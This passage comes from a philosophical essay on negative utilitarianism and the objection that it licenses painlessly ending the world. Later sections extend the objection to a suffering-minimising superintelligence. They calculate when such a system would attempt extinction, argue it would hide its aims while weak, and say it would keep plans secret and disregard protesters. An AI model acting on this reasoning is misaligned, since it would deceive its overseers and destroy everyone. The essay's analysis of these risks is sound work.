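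His later argument concerns utilitronium, hypothetical matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Classical utilitarians think more pleasure is better wherever it occurs. Human brains use matter for many other purposes, and with advanced technology the same matter could presumably produce far more pleasure if it did nothing else. Classical utilitarians would then have to convert everything within reach, including people and animals, and spread the conversion through space at close to the speed of light. Pearce adds that utilitarians have no good reason to discount happiness because it lies far in the future, so they would already have a duty to work towards this "shockwave". Negative utilitarians have no further duties once suffering is gone, so he concludes that they can support an advanced civilisation that classical utilitarians must destroy.

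Pearce qualifies the argument. He writes that for the foreseeable future, even strict classical utilitarians must work for gradients of intelligent bliss. He also suggests a compromise in which utilitronium fills the universe except for an island of minds that go on living. He thinks most of the islanders wouldn't mind, just as most people today wouldn't care if someone converted a rock on the far side of the moon into utilitronium.

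His questioner in the Omelas discussion had assumed that negative utilitarians supported gradients of well-being only as a compromise. He pointed out that if compromises count, classical utilitarians won't kill everyone either. Pearce never really answers this. He compares what classical utilitarianism requires in principle with what negative utilitarianism recommends in practice. In principle, an absolute negative utilitarian thinks an empty universe is just as good as a paradise without suffering, and so may painlessly end the paradise. If there is any risk that suffering will return, ending the paradise becomes a duty, at least for someone certain of the theory, because Pearce has said that the slightest risk would then be too high.

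Knutsson makes the comparison more carefully, though he calls classical utilitarianism "traditional". He describes five cases in which one person can painlessly kill everyone. The verdicts below apply when the only alternative is to leave everyone alone.

| Case | What the killing would do | Right for a classical utilitarian? | Right for a negative utilitarian? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination | End all sentient life on Earth | Only if the future holds no more happiness than suffering | Yes |
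| Paradise with Suffering | End a paradise that would contain a little suffering | No | Yes |
| Traditional Utilitarian Elimination | End a world whose future total would be negative | Yes | Yes |
| Suboptimal Earth | Replace everyone with beings who have more well-being in total | Yes | Only if suffering doesn't rise |
| Suboptimal Paradise | Replace a paradise without suffering with a slightly happier one | Yes | Yes, as a tie, if the newcomers don't suffer |

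Knutsson credits Paradise with Suffering to *The Pinprick Argument*, and Suboptimal Paradise to the Facebook posts that Pearce collected in *Social Media Pre-2014* (2013). He credits Suboptimal Earth to those posts and to the philosopher Dale Jamieson, who discussed a similar argument in 1984.

In Suboptimal Earth, the two theories differ in a way that favours Pearce. Suppose that if people survive, the future will hold 1,000 units of happiness and 600 of suffering, a net total of 400. If someone kills and replaces them, it will hold 5,000 units of happiness and 2,000 of suffering, a net total of 3,000. A classical utilitarian must kill everyone for the extra 2,600 units, while a negative utilitarian must not, because suffering would rise from 600 to 2,000. But if the killer could also kill everyone without replacing them, suffering would fall to zero, and a negative utilitarian would have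 to do that.

Knutsson finds the verdicts of classical utilitarianism more objectionable. He argues that killing to prevent something worse is among the least objectionable kinds of killing, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots someone who is about to attack the public. Killing to make room for happier beings has no such excuse. But his examples are not very close to world destruction. The animal benefits from being killed and the attacker is a threat, while most of the people in Smart's example are neither in agony nor dangerous, and want to live.

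He also argues that losing the present world would be a small loss, because most sentient beings fare badly. He cites two experts, F. Bailey Norwood and Sara Shields, who rated the lives of American farm animals from −10 to 10. Both gave caged hens low scores (−8 from Norwood, −7 from Shields), but Norwood gave chickens raised for meat 3 and Shields gave them −8. Because there are so many chickens, a classical utilitarian who agreed with Shields might have to conclude that the world's total welfare is negative. Classical and negative utilitarianism would then both favour ending the world.

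Another of Knutsson's defences is that positive well-being doesn't exist. He reports that even at the high points of his life he has felt mainly relief. If nothing is better than neutral, a painless death deprives nobody of anything good. Pearce can't use this defence, because he looks forward to lives far above hedonic zero.

### A counterexample without a classical match?

In *Against negative utilitarianism*, Gustafsson (2022) grants that many familiar counterexamples to negative utilitarianism have counterparts that apply to classical utilitarianism, and so give no reason to prefer the classical view. He offers a new one that he thinks has no such counterpart, which Magnus Vinding quotes in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*. In one outcome, everyone gets a century of pure bliss followed by a pinprick. In the other, one person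 gets a century of torture and everyone else gets a century of neither pleasure nor pain. If the torture is as bad as ten billion pinpricks and there are twenty billion people, the blissful outcome contains twice as much suffering, so a strict negative utilitarian must choose the torture.

Gustafsson thinks that everybody would strongly prefer the blissful outcome, which is also more equal and contains less torture. Vinding replies with a choice between two other outcomes. In the first, everyone has a century of neutral experience and then one tiny pain. In the second, one person is tortured for a century, while everyone else has 50 years of tiny pains, 50 years of equally intense tiny pleasures, and then two more tiny pleasures. With the same numbers, the first outcome scores −20 billion and the second about 40 billion − 10 billion = 30 billion, so a classical utilitarian must allow the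 torture for the sake of pleasures no stronger than a pinprick.

In a footnote, Gustafsson answers that if the tiny pleasures match the tiny pains, most people should prefer the second outcome, or at least not strongly prefer the first. Vinding objects that this assumes what classical utilitarians need to prove, and ignores the person under torture. He also gives a harsher case, in which a classical utilitarian would reject a neutral century for an outcome where nearly everyone gets 50 years of torture, 50 years of equally intense pleasure and one tiny pleasure, while one person suffers for the whole hundred years. In a small informal survey Vinding cites, about 45 per cent of 99 respondents wouldn't accept one minute of intense suffering for any number of extra happy years.

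Vinding shows that classical utilitarianism has terrible implications of its own. But the survey was about intense suffering, so it isn't evidence that people would give up a century of bliss to avoid a pinprick. Vinding's own answer is that no number of pinpricks is as bad as torture. Gustafsson has a separate counterexample to that view, in which avoiding one brief, barely severe pain means giving everyone a century of pain just below the cut-off for severe pain. Vinding replies that the boundary needn't be sharp. Pearce can't easily adopt Vinding's position, because he dismissed such cut-offs as ad hoc in 2005.

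Even if the two kinds of utilitarianism are equally vulnerable, that defends negative utilitarianism only against people who have already narrowed the choice to theories of this kind, and Knutsson claims no more than this. He thinks the problem extends to some mixed theories, such as one that values beauty and courage as well as well-being, since a courageous person might be able to replace the world with a happier and more beautiful one. But under that theory, people should still produce as much value as possible. Pearce's questioner called both kinds of utilitarian crazy, and someone who believes that people have a right not to be killed can agree. She would condemn the killing in all five of Knutsson's cases, and Pearce's only answer to her is that she shouldn't trust her intuitions.

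## A superintelligence that minimises suffering, and the work on s-risks

Smart's objection relied on a ruler with an imaginary weapon. A superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at almost everything, could take the ruler's place. Its designers might give it a negative utilitarian goal simply because "minimise suffering" sounds humane.

Suppose a superintelligence's only goal is to minimise suffering. Suffering would reach zero if nobody who could suffer were left. Whether trying to end all life is worthwhile depends on the chance of success. Say the future will contain 1,000 units of suffering if nobody interferes. A successful attempt would cause 50 units of distress, and a failed one would provoke a backlash that adds 500 units to the original 1,000. A person with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success should expect about 1,499 units from trying, and so shouldn't try.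 A system with a 99 per cent chance should expect (0.99 × 50) + (0.01 × 1,500) = 64.5 units. With these numbers, trying is the better choice if the chance of success is above about 34.5 per cent.

Pearce's practical reasons for restraint, such as likely failure and distress, therefore apply mainly to agents with little power. An AI system would have the same reasons for restraint while it was weak, so years of peaceful behaviour would be poor evidence of what it would do once it became powerful.

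### Life without suffering, or no life

Pearce would object that a superintelligence could end suffering without killing anyone. The table compares three futures over 300 years, using the earlier figure of eight billion people who each suffer 10 units a year. Reform is assumed to reduce suffering steadily to zero over 30 years.

| Future | Total suffering | What could add to it |
|---|---|---|
| Life goes on as now | 24 trillion units | New sources of suffering |
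| Life without suffering, after reform | 1.2 trillion units | A relapse |
| No life, at once and without warning | 0 | Sentient life evolving again |

The last two futures tie once they arrive, since neither contains any suffering. The delay before the second breaks the tie against it, because people would suffer about 220 million units even if the system finished the reform in a day. A one-in-a-million chance of relapsing into present conditions for 300 years adds another 24 million units on average. The system could guard against a relapse or against new life, but keeping a dead planet dead is presumably easier than making sure that billions of minds never feel pain.

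A lexical negative utilitarian goal hardly changes this, because happiness would matter only if the outcomes tied exactly on suffering. They would tie only if reform were instant and certain to last.

A lexical threshold goal would let the system ignore pinpricks, but any plan that keeps people alive carries some chance that somebody will be tortured. The system must end the world if any chance is too much, while the threshold never matters if only certain torture counts. With a cut-off of 1 per cent, two plans that each carry a 0.6 per cent chance are acceptable separately but forbidden together. The best solution is probably Knutsson's ceiling on the value of happiness. If the ceiling is a million units and a trillion units of torture are at stake, the system should keep people alive only if the chance of torture is below one in a million. This rule is coherent, but a civilisation spread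 through space could contain far more than a trillion units of suffering, and the acceptable chance would shrink in proportion.

Pearce's own doubts about negative utilitarianism do not help with a superintelligence whose only goal is to minimise suffering. Such a system can be unsure how to achieve that goal, but this uncertainty gives it no reason to pursue a different one unless its designers add another goal.

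### Pearce on machine minds

In the discussion about a second Omelas, Pearce wrote that the naive expectation is that negative utilitarians would "program seed AI with a NU utility function" if they could. "Seed AI" means a system that can improve itself. He answered with his usual contrast between gradients of well-being and utilitronium, which explains what he wants but doesn't address what such a system would do.

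In *Transhumanism with Guest Speaker David Pearce*, Pearce asks whether a benevolent superintelligence would conserve something like present life or rearrange matter and energy to produce blissful minds, and answers, "I don't know." He doesn't list an empty universe, though an absolute negative utilitarian would have no moral reason to prefer either option to it. Elsewhere in the same thread he writes that a benevolent superintelligence would never have created a world as monstrous as ours, and presumably wouldn't be biased towards the status quo. Such an agent would have no reason to preserve the world unless it could quickly make the world much better.

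Pearce's main reassurance is that digital computers can't become superintelligences in the full sense. Someone who sees a red ball rolling past has one experience of it, although separate groups of brain cells respond to its colour, shape and movement. The binding problem is how these cells produce a single experience. Pearce believes that digital computers cannot solve it, so they will never be conscious subjects, and that no increase in speed or complexity will overcome the resulting limits on their thinking. He is also sceptical that software could improve itself in a runaway "intelligence explosion". He expects AI without consciousness, which he calls "zombie" AI, to assist people rather than replace them.

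Even if Pearce is right about consciousness, a system doesn't have to feel anything to pursue a goal. His own remarks in the exchange with Pfhorrest and colleagues support this. He calls AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, a superintelligence compared with grandmasters and also an "ignorant zombie". He then speculates that our descendants might hand control of the reachable universe to zombie AIs, which would prevent suffering from ever returning without really understanding what they were doing. Machines capable of that could also end life on Earth. His more recent hope that AI will cut the work of genetic reform from centuries to decades also assumes that unconscious machines can be extremely capable.

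A system that had never felt pain might be bad at recognising it. This makes the problem worse, because genetic reform requires an accurate theory of which brain states are painful, while killing everything that has a brain requires hardly any theory.

Pearce is more hopeful about conscious superintelligences. He thinks pleasure and pain reveal a measure of value built into the world, and that a mind able to take up every point of view would act on everyone's suffering as if it were its own. That would rule out cruelty and indifference, but not a painless end to the world, which Pearce considers acceptable in principle.

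A machine could also arrive at something like negative utilitarianism without its designers choosing it. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (2017), Thomas Metzinger imagines a superintelligence that concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth. It knows that evolved creatures can't see this because of their "existence bias", and decides to act benevolently. Lukas Gloor's *A reply to Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment* describes the system as one that people built to help them think about ethics. Metzinger's thought experiment gives no evidence that a machine would reason this way. But it is awkward for Pearce, who also says that natural selection has distorted our intuitions about extinction, because his argument would give the machine grounds to ignore people who protested at its verdict.

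### S-risks and the case for cooperation

Writers who give priority to reducing suffering mostly worry about a different outcome, in which the future contains far more suffering than the past. The EA Forum's *S-risk* entry defines an s-risk, or suffering risk, as a risk of creating suffering on an astronomical scale. One example would be a civilisation that spread through the galaxy and treated some of its minds as factory farms treat chickens.

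Suffering-focused ethics is much broader than negative utilitarianism. Some of its supporters also value happiness, knowledge or rights, and many reject the idea that people must always produce the best outcome. Even classical utilitarians can prioritise reducing suffering in practice, because they think misery is easier to reduce than joy is to create. Most of these people have ordinary reasons not to kill everyone, so Smart's objection doesn't apply to them.

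The Center for Reducing Suffering and the Center on Long-Term Risk do much of the research on s-risks. Pearce has served on the advisory board of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which concentrates on AI. The center has an experimental programme on the personas of AI models and a theoretical programme on "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to the way agents bargain that leave no party worse off.

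The anonymous *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ* (2015), which Pearce hosts on one of his websites, is the best-known statement of why negative utilitarians shouldn't try to end the world. It accepts that painlessly obliterating the universe would be good in theory, but adds that abolishing suffering through science would be equally good by negative utilitarian standards and much better by everybody else's.

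Their central argument is that a decent future and no future differ much less in suffering than a decent future and a terrible one. Suppose an empty future contains no suffering, a decent one 100 units and a terrible one 100,000. If the chance of the terrible future is 1 per cent and a decent one is otherwise certain, the expected total is 99 + 1,000 = 1,099 units. A 1 per cent chance of preventing any future at all would reduce that total by about 11 units. Lowering the chance of the terrible future from 1 to 0.9 per cent would reduce it by about 100, and people with other values would help to do this.

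The FAQ gives four more specific reasons:

- Trying to destroy the world is close to the worst thing negative utilitarians could do in the eyes of other people, and would end any chance of cooperation.
- Wars, arms races and the collapse of civilisation might only delay the settlement of space, and leave it to people with worse values.
- An uncontrolled AI might create suffering in pursuit of some unrelated goal. The standard example is a system that turns everything into paperclips. Paperclips don't suffer, but the system might run simulations of sentient creatures for research or build sentient workers. A controlled AI would probably reflect some human concern about suffering, and might prevent it elsewhere in the universe.
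- Extinction is irreversible, and people may be wrong about the facts or about their own values. When many people could each act alone, the one who most overestimates the benefits is the likeliest to act.

This is a strong case for anyone alive today, but most of it depends on the agent being weak. In the example, cooperation brings the expected total down to 999 units. A system with a 99.9 per cent chance of ending all life painlessly should expect only 0.001 × 100,000 = 100 units, even if failure made the terrible future certain. It would also have little to gain from cooperating with people who couldn't stop it. Doubt about values would still count against ending all life, but only for a system whose goal allowed for such doubt.

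Pearce's other beliefs weaken the case further. He told the forum that he takes s-risks seriously, "although not all s-risks". If digital computers can't be conscious, as he believes, then simulated creatures can't suffer, and much of the FAQ's third reason no longer applies. An unconscious AI that painlessly killed everyone and filled space with paperclips would leave no suffering behind. Pearce intends his view of machine minds to calm fears about AI, but it also removes one of the better reasons a negative utilitarian has to fear a takeover by unconscious machines. He hopes that our descendants will send "rescue missions" to any planets where animals suffer, which would be a reason to keep civilisation going. But he also thinks that life on Earth is probably alone in the observable universe, so there is probably nobody to rescue.

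The FAQ says that shelters to help humanity survive a catastrophe may be bad on a negative utilitarian view, because the survivors might rebuild a less humane civilisation. It advises explaining this to the people building the shelters and perhaps striking a bargain with them, but not obstructing them.

Its authors also worry that someone might naively try to destroy the world, and they want supporters to promote negative utilitarianism only in a cooperative form. In May 2025, a man died bombing a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. ASIS International reported that a purported manifesto, which the FBI had not authenticated at the time, cited negative utilitarianism among other fringe philosophies. According to The Intercept (2025), the manifesto recommended a YouTuber who is a leading figure in efilism, a fringe movement related to antinatalism, and who denounced the attack the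 next day.

### Buttons, rules and needs

Some suffering-focused writers accept Smart's conclusion for imaginary cases and argue that it is less shocking than it looks. They imagine a button that instantly ends a world, and suggest that people may refuse to press it only because they are attached to what already exists or because acting feels worse than standing by. Asking whether it would be right to create the same world from nothing corrects for this. The strict view still favours an empty world in the hardest case, where everyone lives blissfully in a private simulation, so nobody's death affects anyone else, and one person will feel a moment's discomfort.

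The test works well against worlds like Omelas, which many people would refuse to create. It supports the strict view much less in the hardest case, because plenty of people would happily create that world. The test also relies on the assumption that ending lives is morally the same as never starting them. Someone who thinks that living people have a claim not to be killed will reject that assumption, and not necessarily out of bias.

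In practice, the same writers defend an almost absolute rule against violence. People easily persuade themselves that their circumstances are exceptional, so they should make the rule part of their character instead of recalculating each time. The writers add that consequentialists shouldn't fixate on reaching a perfect final state, because the last reduction to zero suffering is worth no more than any other reduction of the same size. This advice is sensible for humans, but a superintelligence that could end all life painlessly really would be in exceptional circumstances. If it followed the rule only because rules usually reduce suffering, it would have a reason to stop. Designers who wanted the rule to hold would have to write it into the superintelligence's goal.

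Häyry changes the theory itself in a similar way. He recognises two fundamental needs, to avoid suffering and to run one's own life, and treats the frustration of either as equally bad. He tests the theory on a "Big Red Button" that, much like Smart's weapon, would make humanity vanish. On his theory, humanity can accept the suffering that comes with continuing to exist, and the person at the button has no say in that decision. Those who disagree may end their own lives but nobody else's. Voluntary extinction would be rational, but nobody has a duty to bring it about. He also extends some protection to animals, because their behaviour suggests a will to survive.

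Adding autonomy to the list of needs isn't enough to get this result. Suppose each killing frustrates the victim's autonomy by 100 units, and each future life would contain 5 units of frustrated needs. Killing eight billion people would frustrate autonomy by 800 billion units, and preventing 160 billion future lives would exactly offset that. A machine that minimised frustrated needs would press the button if it expected more future lives than that. The FAQ concedes the same about minimising frustrated preferences. People's wish to live counts against killing them, but enough future frustration would outweigh it.

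Häyry avoids the sum by not applying his theory to cases where reducing one person's frustration increases another's. He leaves those cases to a fuller ethical analysis, and he admits that this adds a rule limiting the pursuit of good outcomes. His answer depends mostly on that rule, which is vague at the crucial point. Future children will suffer if humanity continues, and they have agreed to nothing. In his discussion of parenthood, Häyry treats this as a conflict that needs further analysis, and it is hard to see why the button should be different. His theory is still a better goal for a powerful machine than strict negative utilitarianism, because a machine that followed it would at least not settle such conflicts by arithmetic.

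### Would extinction by superintelligence be bad?

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On "equivalence" views, extinction is bad only if the process is. On "further-loss" views, the state is bad too, because it means losing future happiness, art and unfinished projects. "Pro-extinctionists" think the state would be better than continued existence. Nearly everyone in all three camps agrees that a process involving suffering or involuntary early death would be bad.

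A strict negative utilitarian agrees with pro-extinctionists that extinction is better than life as it is now, but considers extinction and life without suffering equally good. The sharpest disagreement is about the process of reaching either state, since the strict view doesn't count an early death as bad in itself.

Torres considers several ways a superintelligence might cause extinction. It could persuade everyone to stop having children, so that humanity died out over about 120 years. It could attack with drones and engineered diseases, or kill everyone instantly and without warning. Torres also suggests that people who knew the end was coming could feel more despair than they would in an ordinary disaster, which would give a suffering-minimising system a reason to keep its plans secret.

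Most pro-extinctionists would accept only voluntary extinction. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, thinks humanity should die out by having no children, but he rejects killing. A strict negative utilitarian has to rank the options by how much suffering they involve. If the population fell steadily from eight billion to zero over 120 years, and each person suffered 10 units a year, voluntary extinction would involve 4.8 trillion units of suffering, while instant killing would involve none. Even the violent attack would be better than voluntary extinction if it caused the average victim less than 600 units of suffering, the amount in 60 years of ordinary life.
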